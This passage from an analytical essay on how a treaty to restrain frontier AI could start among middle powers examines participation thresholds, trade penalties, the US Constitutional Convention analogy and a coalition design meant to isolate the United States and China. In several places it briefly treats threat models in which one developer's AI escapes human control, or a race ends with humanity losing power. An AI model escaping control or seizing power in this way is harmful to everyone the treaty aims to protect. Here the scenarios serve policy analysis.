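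Other economists give thresholds a larger role. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models a three-stage game in which states choose the threshold, then decide whether to join, and then decide what to do. A coalition of some but not all states forms, and the threshold holds it together. This helps explain why even a state that expects to stay out might agree to a high threshold. In the worked example, an outsider gets 180 from a treaty of sixty and only 12 from a treaty of four. But a state that votes for a high threshold may still doubt that 59 others would respect it.

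Evidence from practice is mixed. The timber agreement described earlier included a lower, provisional threshold in case the first one was not met, as one would expect if the objection is right. But the states that ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have waited decades without bringing it into force among themselves. They probably see little value in a ban that binds only them, so they have less reason to go ahead than the 59 states in the example. Negotiating a replacement also takes years, and some governments would need their parliaments' approval again. A threshold need not be perfectly credible to help, but *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) points out that little was known about how well such rules promote cooperation, even though almost every environmental treaty has one.

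### Penalties for staying out

Members can also penalise outsiders in an area the treaty doesn't cover, such as trade. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes this for carbon emissions. Members of his club would agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide, which each could impose through a tax or a market in permits. They would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members to make them join. A duty on only the carbon content of imports would affect too little trade to do this. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a carbon duty would give the operators of its coal-fired power stations little reason to cut emissions.

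Most sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, which weakens the threat. Nordhaus relies on the finding that a small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep the market. Club members would then have no reason to exempt outsiders from the tariff. The tariff therefore avoids the problem with the threshold of 60, where the states making the threat would be the first to suffer if they carried it out.

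Nordhaus tested the design in a model of the world economy with 15 regions, combining four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent. He looked for coalitions that no group of regions would want to change by joining or leaving together, a stricter test than considering one region at a time. Thirty-eight of the 44 combinations produced a stable result, and the other six moved back and forth among similar coalitions.

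No region joined at any target carbon price without a tariff on non-members. At $12.50 and $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. But at $100, even a 10 per cent tariff could not bring in every region, and at middling tariffs the world's average carbon price was lower than with the $50 target. Most countries preferred paying the tariff to joining, and because few had joined, few were charging it.

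His calculation for the United States shows where the incentive comes from. He assumes a carbon price of $25 and that all the other high-income countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on outsiders | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 per cent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The tariff turns a loss from joining into a large gain. The United States still loses 1.2 billion a year on climate policy itself, but it gains 36.7 billion on trade by charging the tariff to countries that remain outside. That income shrinks as those countries join.

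Nordhaus acknowledges that his model assumes outsiders do not retaliate, and that a uniform tariff would conflict with current trade law. He proposes amending that law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. He also warns of serious danger to the open trading system, and calls the study an extended example rather than a specific proposal. The assumption about retaliation is probably the weakest for AI. Members benefit from their tariffs only if nobody retaliates, and the US sanctions on the International Criminal Court suggest that the United States would.

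As the carbon price rises from $25 to $100, the cost of joining climbs steeply while the cost of the tariff stays the same. A small tariff would likewise be unlikely to persuade the United States or China to join a treaty with a demand as large as ending the training of their most advanced AI systems. Requiring only safety tests and incident reports would be closer to the $25 case.

### States that bring in the rest

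In the problems discussed so far, each new member makes outsiders more comfortable staying out. In some other problems, each new member gives the next state a stronger reason to join. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2011) defines a tipping set as a group of states that can bring in all the others by joining. If a small tipping set exists, diplomats can concentrate on it.

Unleaded petrol is a historical example. The United States moved first and paid to find a substitute for lead and to work out how engines had to change. Japanese and European carmakers sold many cars in America, so they had to build the new engines at once. Other countries then had little left to pay for except changes to their refineries.

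Heal and Kunreuther also give a numerical example with ten players, which can stand for states. A state that joins gets 1 for every other state that has joined. A state that stays out gets 0.91 times its own number, so state one gets 0.91 and state ten gets 9.1. No state wants to join first. But if state ten joins, state one follows because it can get 1 instead of 0.91. State two can then get 2 instead of 1.82, and so on up to state nine. If any other state goes first, only those with lower numbers follow, so only state ten can bring in all the rest by itself.

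The paper wrongly treats universal membership as stable in this example. Even after all the others have joined, state ten gets only 9 inside the treaty, against 9.1 outside, so it would leave, and the others would then leave one by one. Lowering the multiplier from 0.91 to 0.89 would make universal membership stable. Otherwise, somebody has to keep paying state ten a little more than 0.1 to stay. The state whose membership matters most may also have the best alternative to joining, which is roughly the position of the United States in AI.

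Heal and Kunreuther show that a climate treaty has a tipping set, meaning a group of states whose joining leads all the others to join, if the cost of joining falls as more states join, the cost of staying out does not fall, and staying out eventually becomes more expensive than joining. The European Union had adopted strong climate policies and urged others to follow, but not all of them did. Heal and Kunreuther conclude that the Union was not a tipping set by itself, though it might be part of one, perhaps with China.

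An AI treaty could meet the first condition in part. Founders could pay to develop verification methods that later members would get cheaply, much as American drivers and refiners paid for the move away from leaded gasoline. For the United States and China, however, the main drawback of joining is the risk of falling behind each other. That risk would hardly change if Brazil or Canada joined, but it would fall a great deal for either power if the other joined. A tipping set for frontier AI would therefore probably have to include one of them, unless the founders could put states that stayed out at a severe disadvantage.

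### A danger that any one developer can cause

In the example of 100 states, restraint by any state helps a little. Some dangers from AI may not work like that. If one developer could build a system that escaped human control and did harm everywhere, restraint by all the others would not prevent the harm. Nordhaus notes that his model leaves out catastrophic thresholds of this general kind, and that they would raise different problems for treaty design.

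A state is capable here if it has a developer that could cause the disaster. Suppose every state gains 100 if all the capable states stop, and nothing if even one continues. A founding group with no capable state then produces no direct benefit, however many members it has. If each founder gives up 2 to take part, it ends up 2 worse off.

The founders can gain only by making the capable states more likely to stop. Let *p* be the chance that all the capable states stop without the founding group, and *q* the chance with it. A founder's expected gain is 100(*q* − *p*) − 2, which is positive only if the group raises the chance by more than 2 percentage points. Each founder can expect to gain 3 if the group raises the chance from 5 to 10 per cent, but to lose 1 if the chance rises only from 5 to 6 per cent.

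An increase of two percentage points is small, but no government could measure whether a treaty had achieved it. The cost could also be higher than 2. If the United States or China punished the founders and the cost rose to 10, the chance would have to rise by more than 10 points. A treaty that antagonised either power might even lower the chance, and the founders would then bear the cost and be less safe.

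The number of states able to cause the disaster matters as well. If there are two, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that both stop is 9 per cent. If the founders raise each state's chance to 35 per cent, the joint chance rises by 3.25 points to 12.25 per cent, and the effort is worthwhile. With four such states, the same improvement raises the joint chance by only 0.7 points, and the effort leaves the founders worse off. Assuming independence is pessimistic, since a state may be much more willing to stop once its rival has agreed to. Still, a founding group has reason to act before more countries acquire the ability to cause the disaster.

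The case in which restraint is worthless until every capable state stops is also an extreme one. Suppose two developers each have a 50 per cent chance of causing the disaster. The world's chance of avoiding it is 25 per cent if both continue, 50 per cent if one stops and 100 per cent if both do. Stopping the first developer adds 25 percentage points, and stopping the second adds 50. In that case, a founding group that brought in only the United States or only China would have achieved part of its aim.

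*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models whether a state that leads in AI would join a treaty. Such a state will stay out if it is likely enough to win the race, values victory highly and sees little risk of catastrophe. Even with an 80 per cent chance of winning, it may prefer a treaty under plausible assumptions about the value of victory and the risk of catastrophe. If it does not, the states behind it can offer concessions. The founders could therefore make a leading state more likely to join by producing convincing evidence of the risk or by improving the terms.

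The founders would also face a free-rider problem among themselves. Suppose twenty founders together raise the chance by 10 points, half a point each. Each member gains 10 − 2 = 8, but a member that left would lose only 0.5 and save 2. By Barrett's rule, the stable group would have just five members, who would raise the chance by 2.5 points. A participation threshold of twenty would make each founder pivotal, but it would have the weakness already described, because if one left, the other nineteen could still gain 7.5 each by going ahead. The problem is smaller if influence comes all at once, for example if Washington and Beijing ignore the group until its combined market reaches a certain size. Near that size, the group could lose most of its influence if one large member left, so each large member would have a strong reason to stay.

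## Is the US Constitutional Convention a sound model for an AI treaty?

One plan for starting an AI treaty with a small group of countries is modeled on how the American states replaced their first constitution between 1787 and 1790 without waiting for all thirteen to agree. Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist and entrepreneur, has promoted the plan since 2023 through the Trustless Computing Association, a Geneva-based non-profit he founded. He often cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in March 2023 called the US Constitutional Convention a "platonic ideal" for designing global AI governance.

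### From seven states to an assembly

Guerreschi and Savio, in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention...*, propose starting with a few diverse states, perhaps only seven. These states would design the process, bring in dozens of others and then convene an assembly to write a charter. They would set the assembly's mandate in advance, as well as the rules for electing delegates and approving the charter. Delegates would decide by majority vote, so no single government could block the text. The charter would become binding once 65 per cent of the participating states had ratified it.

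That percentage applies only to participating states. If forty took part, 26 ratifications would be enough, and if only the original seven did, five would be. The essay leaves open whether the charter would then bind participants that had not ratified it. Treaty law does not allow that without their consent.

The assembly would create a new international organisation, which the Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* describes in more detail. One agency would set safety standards and enforce a worldwide ban on dangerous AI, and another would certify secure computer systems. The members would also own a laboratory that would try to match or surpass the best AI developers and would cost at least 15 billion dollars. By about the start of 2025, Guerreschi's funding application *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* was proposing several hundred billion dollars for the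 laboratory.

The laboratory is meant to give states a reason to join before the United States and China do. Outsiders can free ride on other states' restraint, but only members would share the laboratory's technology and profits. It could therefore hold a founding group together when a ban alone could not. But the laboratory would have to be good for this to work, so states with less than a fifth of the world's AI compute would be trying to catch the leaders. If they succeeded, they would add another competitor at the frontier.

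The terms for the United States and China vary between versions of the proposal. Guerreschi and Savio would let them join at any time, on equal terms or with moderately more say than other states. The initiative's description adds that if one of them joined, its participation would be suspended until the other joined. In *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, Guerreschi (2024) said they could only join together. That condition protects each from being bound alone, but it also lets either one keep the other out.

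In the same speech, he argued that the great powers' approval should be the goal of the process and not its starting point. He blames vetoes for the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

### How nine states went ahead

The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, took effect in 1781. Article XIII allowed a change only if Congress agreed and every state's legislature then confirmed it (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *The Articles of Confederation, Article XIII*, 2024). In November 1782 Rhode Island's lower house unanimously rejected a plan to let Congress collect a duty on imports, and that refusal alone was enough to stop it. New York blocked a second version in 1786 by attaching conditions that Congress would not accept.

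In September 1786, twelve delegates from New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Virginia met in Annapolis, Maryland, to discuss trade. Four other states had appointed delegates who never arrived. The report in Teaching American History's *Annapolis Convention Resolution* shows that the twelve thought they could do little. They declined to proceed with "so partial and defective a representation" and proposed that all the states meet in Philadelphia the following May. They still expected every state legislature to confirm whatever that meeting produced.

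The five states at Annapolis were not much of a founding group. They had come to a general meeting that most states missed, and they agreed only to ask for another with better attendance. Guerreschi and Savio go further, writing that the five decided to convene a convention to build a true federation.

Lawson's *From Annapolis to Philadelphia (1786–1787)* records that Congress called the Philadelphia convention in February 1787 for "the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation". Rhode Island's legislature refused three times to send delegates. The other twelve states took part between May and September, with one vote each, and wrote a new constitution instead of revising the Articles. Under Article VII, the constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it, but only among the states that had ratified. The drafters also asked for specially elected conventions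 to ratify it, which bypassed the state legislatures that stood to lose power.

In *The Federalist*, James Madison, one of the Constitution's drafters, defended abandoning unanimity. He compared the Articles of Confederation to a treaty between independent states, and argued that when one party breaks a treaty, the others are free to leave it.

New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify on 21 June 1788. The remaining four followed over the next two years.

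| State | Ratified | Vote | States already in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 25 June 1788 | 89–79 | 9 |
| New York | 26 July 1788 | 30–27 | 10 |
| North Carolina | 21 November 1789 | 194–77 | 11 |
| Rhode Island | 29 May 1790 | 34–32 | 12 |

Rhode Island's voters rejected the Constitution in March 1788 by 2,714 to 238, although *The Documentary History of the Ratification of the Constitution* notes that many supporters boycotted the vote. Staying out was comfortable at first. EBSCO's *Rhode Island Ratifies the Constitution* explains that the state had prospered under the Articles of Confederation, which left it in control of its own trade.

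That changed once the new government started work in March 1789, because Rhode Island now faced the duties Congress charged foreigners. *Rhode Island Chronology, 1772–1790* (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2023) gives the sequence of events. Providence and Newport petitioned Congress for an exemption in August 1789. In January 1790, after the governor broke a tie in the upper house, the legislature called a convention and also asked for further trade concessions. The convention met in March and adjourned without deciding. In mid-May the US Senate voted 13 to 8 (according to Voteview, a database of votes in Congress) to pass a bill that would ban goods from Rhode Island and demand money from the state. Less than two weeks later, Rhode Island ratified by two votes.

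The Senate's threat probably helped, but by then the state also had less to lose by ratifying. It had been paying off its war debt in depreciated paper money, which the Constitution forbids states to issue, and it finished in September 1789. The legislature had also called the convention four months before the Senate acted. But the convention ratified by only two votes, so even a slight effect from the threat could have decided the outcome.

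### A large state changes its mind

New York's ratification is Guerreschi's best evidence. Opponents of the Constitution won 46 of the 65 seats in the state's convention, which opened four days before New Hampshire's vote. Within weeks, the delegates learned that New Hampshire and Virginia had both ratified. They could no longer stop the new union, only decide whether to join it. Supporters warned that New York City might break away from the state and join by itself. Enough opponents gave way for the convention to ratify by three votes.

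Under the old rule of unanimity, New York could have blocked the Constitution by refusing to ratify it, so opponents there would have had good reason to hold firm. The threshold of nine states removed that veto. It also let the other states start without making concessions to win New York's consent.

Virginia fits the pattern less well. Its delegates voted before news from New Hampshire reached them, and many thought their state might be the ninth to ratify. They may have ratified partly because they thought their state was pivotal. So only one of the two large latecomers clearly joined because the union was forming without it.

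The founders also made the Constitution easier to accept by agreeing to consider amendments. Massachusetts ratified in February 1788 while recommending amendments, and several later conventions did the same. North Carolina's convention adjourned without ratifying in August 1788, and the state joined after Congress proposed the amendments that became the Bill of Rights. An AI treaty could likewise promise to consider changes that later members want, although some changes that the United States or China wanted might weaken the treaty's limits on their own developers.

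But drafters of an AI treaty don't face a unanimity rule, since a treaty can set its own threshold. Even at a large conference, Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets two-thirds of the states present and voting adopt a text, unless they agree on another rule. Governments often prefer consensus, and Guerreschi is right that it tends to produce weak declarations. Majority voting could produce a stronger text, but the outvoted governments could still decline to ratify it.

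The Rome conference of 1998 did roughly what Guerreschi recommends. It adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court by 120 votes to 7, with the United States and China both opposed. In his keynote, he cites the court as proof that campaigners and small states can start an important treaty. The conference is a closer precedent than the Philadelphia convention because it involved sovereign states from every continent. But it is a discouraging one for his purpose, because neither power has joined the court in the 28 years since, and the United States is now trying to dismantle it.

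### What the thirteen states already shared

The American states had fought a war together, and most of their political leaders shared a language. They already had a common congress, and the *Articles of Confederation* (official text, U.S. Senate, 2020) barred any state from going to war without that congress's consent unless enemies had invaded or were about to. The delegates in 1787 were arguing about how to strengthen an existing union. A state that refused to ratify would lose its place in that union, but the United States and China could ignore a new AI organisation without losing anything they now have, unless its members took something away.

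The first nine states to ratify the Constitution also had more than half of the country's people, according to the 1790 census. They included Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, two of the largest states. Of the states that ratified later, Virginia, the most populous, had about a fifth of the population, and Rhode Island had less than 2 per cent. The founders of an AI treaty would be in a much weaker position without the United States and China. The United States alone has most of the world's compute, and the founders would have little.

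An American state in that position would have had most of the country's wealth and a separate army. The others could still have formed a union without it, but they could hardly have used a trade bill to scare it into joining, as the Senate tried to do with a small state that depended on its neighbours' markets.

Members of a federation also usually give up more power than parties to a treaty. The Constitution created a government that could tax citizens directly and courts that could apply its laws to them, and it contained no right to leave. Guerreschi proposes some of this for AI, with an organisation that would enforce bans everywhere by majority rule. It would cover only AI and digital communications and leave decisions at the most local level possible, so its members would give up less than the American states did. But AI is one of the fields in which the United States and China are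 least likely to accept orders from other states.

The Philadelphia convention also shows that a fixed mandate may not hold. Congress limited the delegates to revising the Articles of Confederation, and they ignored the limit. A government invited to a similar assembly could reasonably fear that its delegates would be outvoted on something it had never agreed to discuss. It could refuse to ratify the result, but by then a charter it disliked might already have wide support. The Trustless Computing Association asks how the United States could oppose a process that copies the one behind its own constitution. An American official could answer that the original process overrode the rules under which the delegates met.

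### Would weighted votes make up for unequal power?

Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, accepts that states differ too much in power for one vote each. He calls for "geopolitical realism", by which he means giving China, the United States and other powerful states more weight in the negotiations and a larger share of AI's benefits. The Philadelphia delegates made a comparable bargain, giving each state seats in the House of Representatives according to population and two senators regardless of size. To win southern support, they also made the terrible concession of counting three-fifths of enslaved people towards a state's House seats.

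In the initiative's design, votes would depend mainly on population and economic output. The influence of output would fall to zero as people in the member states gained literacy and internet access. The design gives no exact formula, but a simple one shows what could happen. Suppose half of each state's weight came from its share of world population and half from its share of world output. On rough figures for 2024:

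- The United States would have (4 + 26) ÷ 2 = 15 per cent of the votes if every state joined.
- China would have (17 + 17) ÷ 2 = 17 per cent.

Together they would have 32 per cent of the vote, too little to block a simple majority. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, would be joining a body in which its share was due to drop from 15 per cent to 4 as the weight given to output fell to zero.

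In a small group, the same formula would give the United States and China too many votes. If the founders had 10 per cent of the world's population and output, the two powers would add another 32 percentage points. They would then hold 32 of the 42 points, or about 76 per cent of the votes, and the founders would lose control of the treaty when the two joined.

The drafters could limit both problems by requiring two majorities, one of states and one of weighted votes, much as American laws must pass both chambers of Congress. This would protect small members after the United States and China joined. But neither country would have a veto in a universal body, and each would probably want one before letting other states decide how its companies may build AI.

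Guerreschi's January 2025 post also names Switzerland as a model, but the Swiss case is even harder to copy. The treaty that had joined the cantons since 1815 had no amendment procedure. In 1847, seven Catholic cantons that had formed a separate league lost a civil war against the others in less than a month. The winners then drafted a federal constitution. In 1848, fifteen and a half cantons accepted it and six and a half rejected it (some cantons counted as halves), but it took effect for all of them. The majority could impose it on the rest because it had just defeated most of them in war.

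### Seven interested states

Guerreschi set out an ambitious first timetable in the Trustless Computing Association's *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (October 2023). He hoped that a critical mass of states would agree on the assembly's rules by the end of 2024, and that the assembly would then meet in Geneva for two months in 2025.

In March 2024 Guerreschi's organisation met the United Nations missions of four African and South American states in Geneva, and three of the four sent their ambassadors. That month he wrote in *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* that he was close to gathering five to seven states. Shortly afterwards, the Trustless Computing Association acknowledged in *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger* that he had failed. Seven states had shown some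 interest, but only "one small state", which it did not name, had agreed to take part in the planned summit or join the initiative. The association postponed the summit from June.

A preparatory event for experts and campaigners did take place that month in Italy, near the G7 summit. The summit it was meant to prepare for was postponed to November 2024 and then to spring 2025. In autumn 2024 the Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* (2024) set new targets of three to seven states by December and at least 15 to 30 by November 2025. Guerreschi's progress reports from late 2025 to autumn 2026 list advisers, campaign groups and meetings, but no member states.

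These results are poor evidence about whether the plan could work with proper backing, because the organisation had one full-time volunteer and almost no money. A government might ignore an unknown non-profit but listen to Brazil or Canada. Even so, the attempt casts doubt on Guerreschi's belief that others will join easily once a few states have. He never recruited those first few, although he offered early members extra votes and economic advantages. State legislatures appointed the delegates who met at Annapolis, but no government has yet appointed any to his assembly.

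### From Geneva to Washington

In 2024 Guerreschi brought together several campaign groups, including PauseAI, in the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. At first the coalition sought a critical mass of smaller states while also trying to interest the American and Chinese leaders. In his January 2025 post, Guerreschi still argued against leaving the treaty to those two governments. He wrote that other states would refuse to comply with strict bans and inspections they had no part in designing.

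By early 2026 Guerreschi had reversed the order. He wrote that a perfect treaty signed by a hundred countries would not matter without the United States and China, and that neither Xi Jinping nor Donald Trump was likely to accept a treaty led by others. He thought Xi was already open to global rules, so the task was to persuade Trump. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI called this a pivot "from broad state engagement to targeted influencer persuasion".

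The coalition wrote a 356-page memo profiling people who might sway the president, including Vice President JD Vance, Altman, Elon Musk and Pope Leo XIV. By its own count, it made more than 85 contacts on a tour of the United States in October 2025, including 23 officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It held a first round-table meeting in Washington in September 2026, then turned the series into private consultations on a treaty led by the United States and China. It says it has "working channels" to four of the twelve power brokers it wants to reach. In its progress reports, it names no US official who has endorsed such a treaty.

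Readers of Guerreschi's *Persuading Trump of a proper US-China-led AI treaty* doubted the new strategy as well. One argued that a president who has rejected treaties will probably keep rejecting them. Guerreschi replied that Trump's low approval ratings make him more open to trusted advisers with a good plan. The reader's prediction seems safer, since a president who needs a success can look for one in many other places. Another reader asked whether such an unusual group with few connections was suited to persuading powerful people. Guerreschi pointed to the number of meetings on the tour, but this shows that the group can get appointments, not that it has changed anyone's mind.

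His earlier objection still applies to the new plan. If the United States and China wrote the treaty, other governments would have to accept inspections and bans designed by the two states with the most to gain from keeping rivals out of AI.

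## How would a treaty started by middle powers work?

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, propose that middle powers write a treaty, bring it into force among themselves, and then use trade penalties to push the United States and China into joining. Guerreschi abandoned this order. The two organisations want to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Their design is the most detailed for a treaty of this kind. It builds on the group's earlier work, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), about what would happen to middle powers if nobody prevented a race.

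### The Vassal's Wager

The argument starts from the assumption that AI will eventually do most AI research. From then on, the country with the best AI would also improve its AI fastest, so its lead would keep growing. It would eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning military power that no other state could resist. The United States and China would therefore race to gain this advantage first, and the race could end in three ways. The winner might permanently dominate everyone else. It might instead lose control of its AI, and humanity would die out or permanently lose power. Or the country that was behind might attack the leader's AI programme while it still could, starting a major war. An attack is more likely if progress is predictable or easy to observe, because the country behind can then tell that it is about to lose.

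Middle powers could do little alone to stop the superpowers from developing AI. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay them by withholding chips and the machines that make them, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* expects the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but a rival might well not believe a threat to use them over AI research, because it would be unclear which research would trigger an attack and there would be no milder step to take first.

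A middle power could instead ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. The group calls this bet Vassal's Wager. It succeeds only if the ally develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a war with its rivals, and then respects the independence of a country that can no longer resist it. If the chances of these steps were 50, 70, 80 and 70 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, the bet would succeed about 20 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.196).

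These odds are invented, and even low odds would not show that allying is a mistake, because a war or a loss of control would also harm a neutral country. Allying can get a country better treatment if its ally wins, and perhaps slightly raise the ally's chance of winning. So the argument shows that middle powers are in a bad position, but it counts against an alliance only if they have a better option, which the treaty is meant to provide.

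Many governments may still prefer an alliance. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) sees some merit in this, because the next big advance in AI's cyber capabilities is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China, and close access to their technology could offer protection. It adds that some countries would regard full alignment as an unacceptable threat to their sovereignty. The research organisation Forethought suggests a way to make an alliance safer. Middle powers would keep some leverage by building factories, robots and semiconductors and by maintaining any nuclear deterrent they have. They would then use that leverage to ensure that superintelligence, once developed, refuses to crush them. This addresses the last of the four conditions, but it would not prevent a loss of control.

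All of this depends on AI research becoming automated and the leader staying ahead. If progress levels off first, or rivals can quickly copy or steal the leader's models, no country may gain a decisive advantage. The group says it can't forecast that slower case in detail, but it still expects middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage as American and Chinese companies automate large parts of their economies, which would be a reason to negotiate early.

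### From activation to isolation

The design consists of two complementary agreements. One is a "verification framework", with the limits and inspections that every country should eventually accept. The other creates a coalition to pressure outsiders into accepting the framework. The drafters suggest Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft as a possible text for the framework. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains that draft, which is meant to halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed safely.

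The coalition agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, governments could show each other that they were willing to take part, without making large sacrifices or provoking the superpowers. Barrett thinks most participation thresholds play this coordinating role.

After activation, members would control exports to non-members of hardware and software used for AI, and limit imports of AI services from them. The drafters cite as precedents the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars members from selling certain chemicals to non-members, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets members supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under international safeguards. The import limits would hurt members soonest, because their companies would lose some access to the best AI models while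 the United States and China still had them.

The agreement would also set red lines for AI research and attach a penalty to each. One red line might be using AI to do most of a laboratory's research. As a country outside the framework crossed more dangerous lines, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. Members would take each step together, so outsiders could predict the response and no member would have to act first and face retaliation alone. In extreme cases, members could also claim a right of self-defence.

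The drafters expect the coalition to become more attractive as it grows, since members could trade with more countries and outsiders with fewer. Eventually, each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining. Suppose the coalition had 34 per cent of world output. If China joined, it would have about 51 per cent, and the United States would be isolated from half of the world economy. If the United States joined instead, the coalition would have about 60 per cent, and China would be outside it. The drafters predict that the remaining superpower would then join as well, provided this happened early enough.

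The superpower that expected to lose the race would have more reason to join first. It would give up a contest it was losing and gain a large coalition against its rival, a much better option than attacking. But the leader would then have a reason to speed up and try to finish before isolation hurt it. That would be a serious risk for the first to join, because it would have stopped its own most advanced work. The predicted switch therefore depends on penalties hurting the leader before it finishes, and it is uncertain whether trade pressure could work that quickly.

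### Which groups would reach the threshold?

The two parts of the threshold require different kinds of countries. The table gives rough 2025 shares for three hypothetical groups, with output converted at market exchange rates.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich: European Union, UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| Populous: India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh, Ethiopia | 8% | 34% | No |
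| Mixed: the rich group with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |

The rich group has one and a half times the output it needs, but less than half the population it needs. Even with the United States, it would have less than 14 per cent of the world's people. The population requirement therefore prevents rich allies from starting the treaty by themselves, and the output requirement prevents poorer countries from doing so.

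The treaty could take effect without India, but India would be hard to replace. It has about 18 per cent of the world's people, and adding it alone would raise the rich group's share to 27 per cent. India and the European Union would be just enough on their own, with about 21 per cent of world output and 23 per cent of population. Without India, the mixed group needs four of the world's seven most populous countries and clears the population threshold by only about one percentage point, so any of the four could block activation by leaving. Each could bargain over its ratification, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol.

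The European Union is about as important for output as India is for population. Its GDP exceeds China's at current prices (Taipei Times, 2026) and is roughly 18 per cent of the world total. The United States, China and the Union together produce about 61 per cent. A coalition that included none of them would need 20 of the remaining 39 percentage points, or just over half. The Union's share counts in full only if all 27 of its members ratify.

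The treaty would also have to specify how output is measured. India produces about 3.5 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, but more than 8 per cent when adjusted for its lower prices. With that adjustment, the populous group would have about 16 per cent instead of 8, and adding a few more large developing countries could take it past 20.

### Why 20 per cent?

The drafters chose 20 per cent because they thought it was high enough to put real pressure on a superpower and low enough to reach without one. Those reasons would support 15 or 25 per cent about as well.

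Middle powers could more easily reach a lower threshold. At 10 per cent, the rich group would need only one more country with a modest population, such as Kenya. But a smaller coalition would have less effect on the superpowers, and each member would bear more of the retaliation. At 30 per cent, the coalition would need more than half of the output outside the United States and China. Without India, it would also need about half of the people outside those three countries, so India would come close to having a veto. A threshold of around 20 per cent is a sensible compromise.

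Thresholds for output and population have an advantage over one for compute, because on Epoch AI's figures no coalition without either superpower could reach 20 per cent of the world's AI compute. But output and population are poor measures of a state's ability to interrupt the supply of chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea together have about 3.5 per cent of world output and 1 per cent of its people, yet *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* singles out those three for their critical roles in that supply. A coalition could meet both thresholds without any of them and have weak export controls. The drafters could also require some of the main chip suppliers to join, but this would give each named supplier a veto.

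### Would members carry out the penalties?

Once the treaty was active, a government would have to impose penalties that hurt its own economy. The milder penalties are more credible. Nordhaus's small tariff worked in his model because the countries charging it also gained from it. If members cut off the United States, they would lose an important market and supplier, and possibly military protection. The later penalties are therefore less credible, although they are the ones meant to stop the most dangerous research.

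Acting together would help with only part of this. Suppose that 40 members each lose 5 from an embargo, and the United States retaliates with measures that cost them 200 in total. If it spreads these evenly, each member loses another 5, for a total of 10. But it could instead direct all 200 at one member and offer to stop if that member left. Simultaneous penalties alone would not protect the target, but the other members could each pay 5 into a compensation fund so that it lost no more than they did.

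The United States could also reward a country for leaving. If it offered a member 5 and no retaliation, and the member no longer had to take part in the embargo, leaving would make that member 15 better off. The coalition would lose only one of its 40 members, so the departing country might hope that the pressure would continue without it. The drafters acknowledge that their first version did not address this kind of bilateral pressure, and they suggest very heavy penalties for members that leave. In this example, the penalties would have to exceed 15, and the remaining members would have to impose them while also facing American retaliation. Such penalties might also make states less willing to join.

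Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the plan for admitting what it would take for middle powers to influence AI development abroad, but thinks governments would never accept it. He calls it an all-in strategy with "no off-ramps" and great rewards for any member that defects. He argues that many middle powers are already short of money and military strength, and that their leaders have become less willing to spend either on global causes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise expects middle powers' different interests and values to limit solidarity. It predicts that they will cooperate on particular projects, in groups whose members opt in and out.

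The drafters answer that members must be deeply convinced of the danger. They argue that a government would be hard to bribe if it believed that even the best outcome of the race would leave its country under permanent US control. That seems right, but it makes the 20 per cent threshold harder to meet than it looks. A coalition of that size needs countries as different as Germany and Indonesia, and nearly all of them would have to stay convinced through elections and recessions. Leicht thinks it would be "economically suicidal" for countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain to try to halt AI development, but he allows that they might try if the next few years go badly enough for them. So more governments might carry out the penalties after a disaster than would promise to do so now.

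### Is dangerous AI research an armed attack?

To justify self-defence, the coalition would recognise "egregiously dangerous" AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with narrow exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of individual and collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". States must immediately report any use of this right to the Security Council, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

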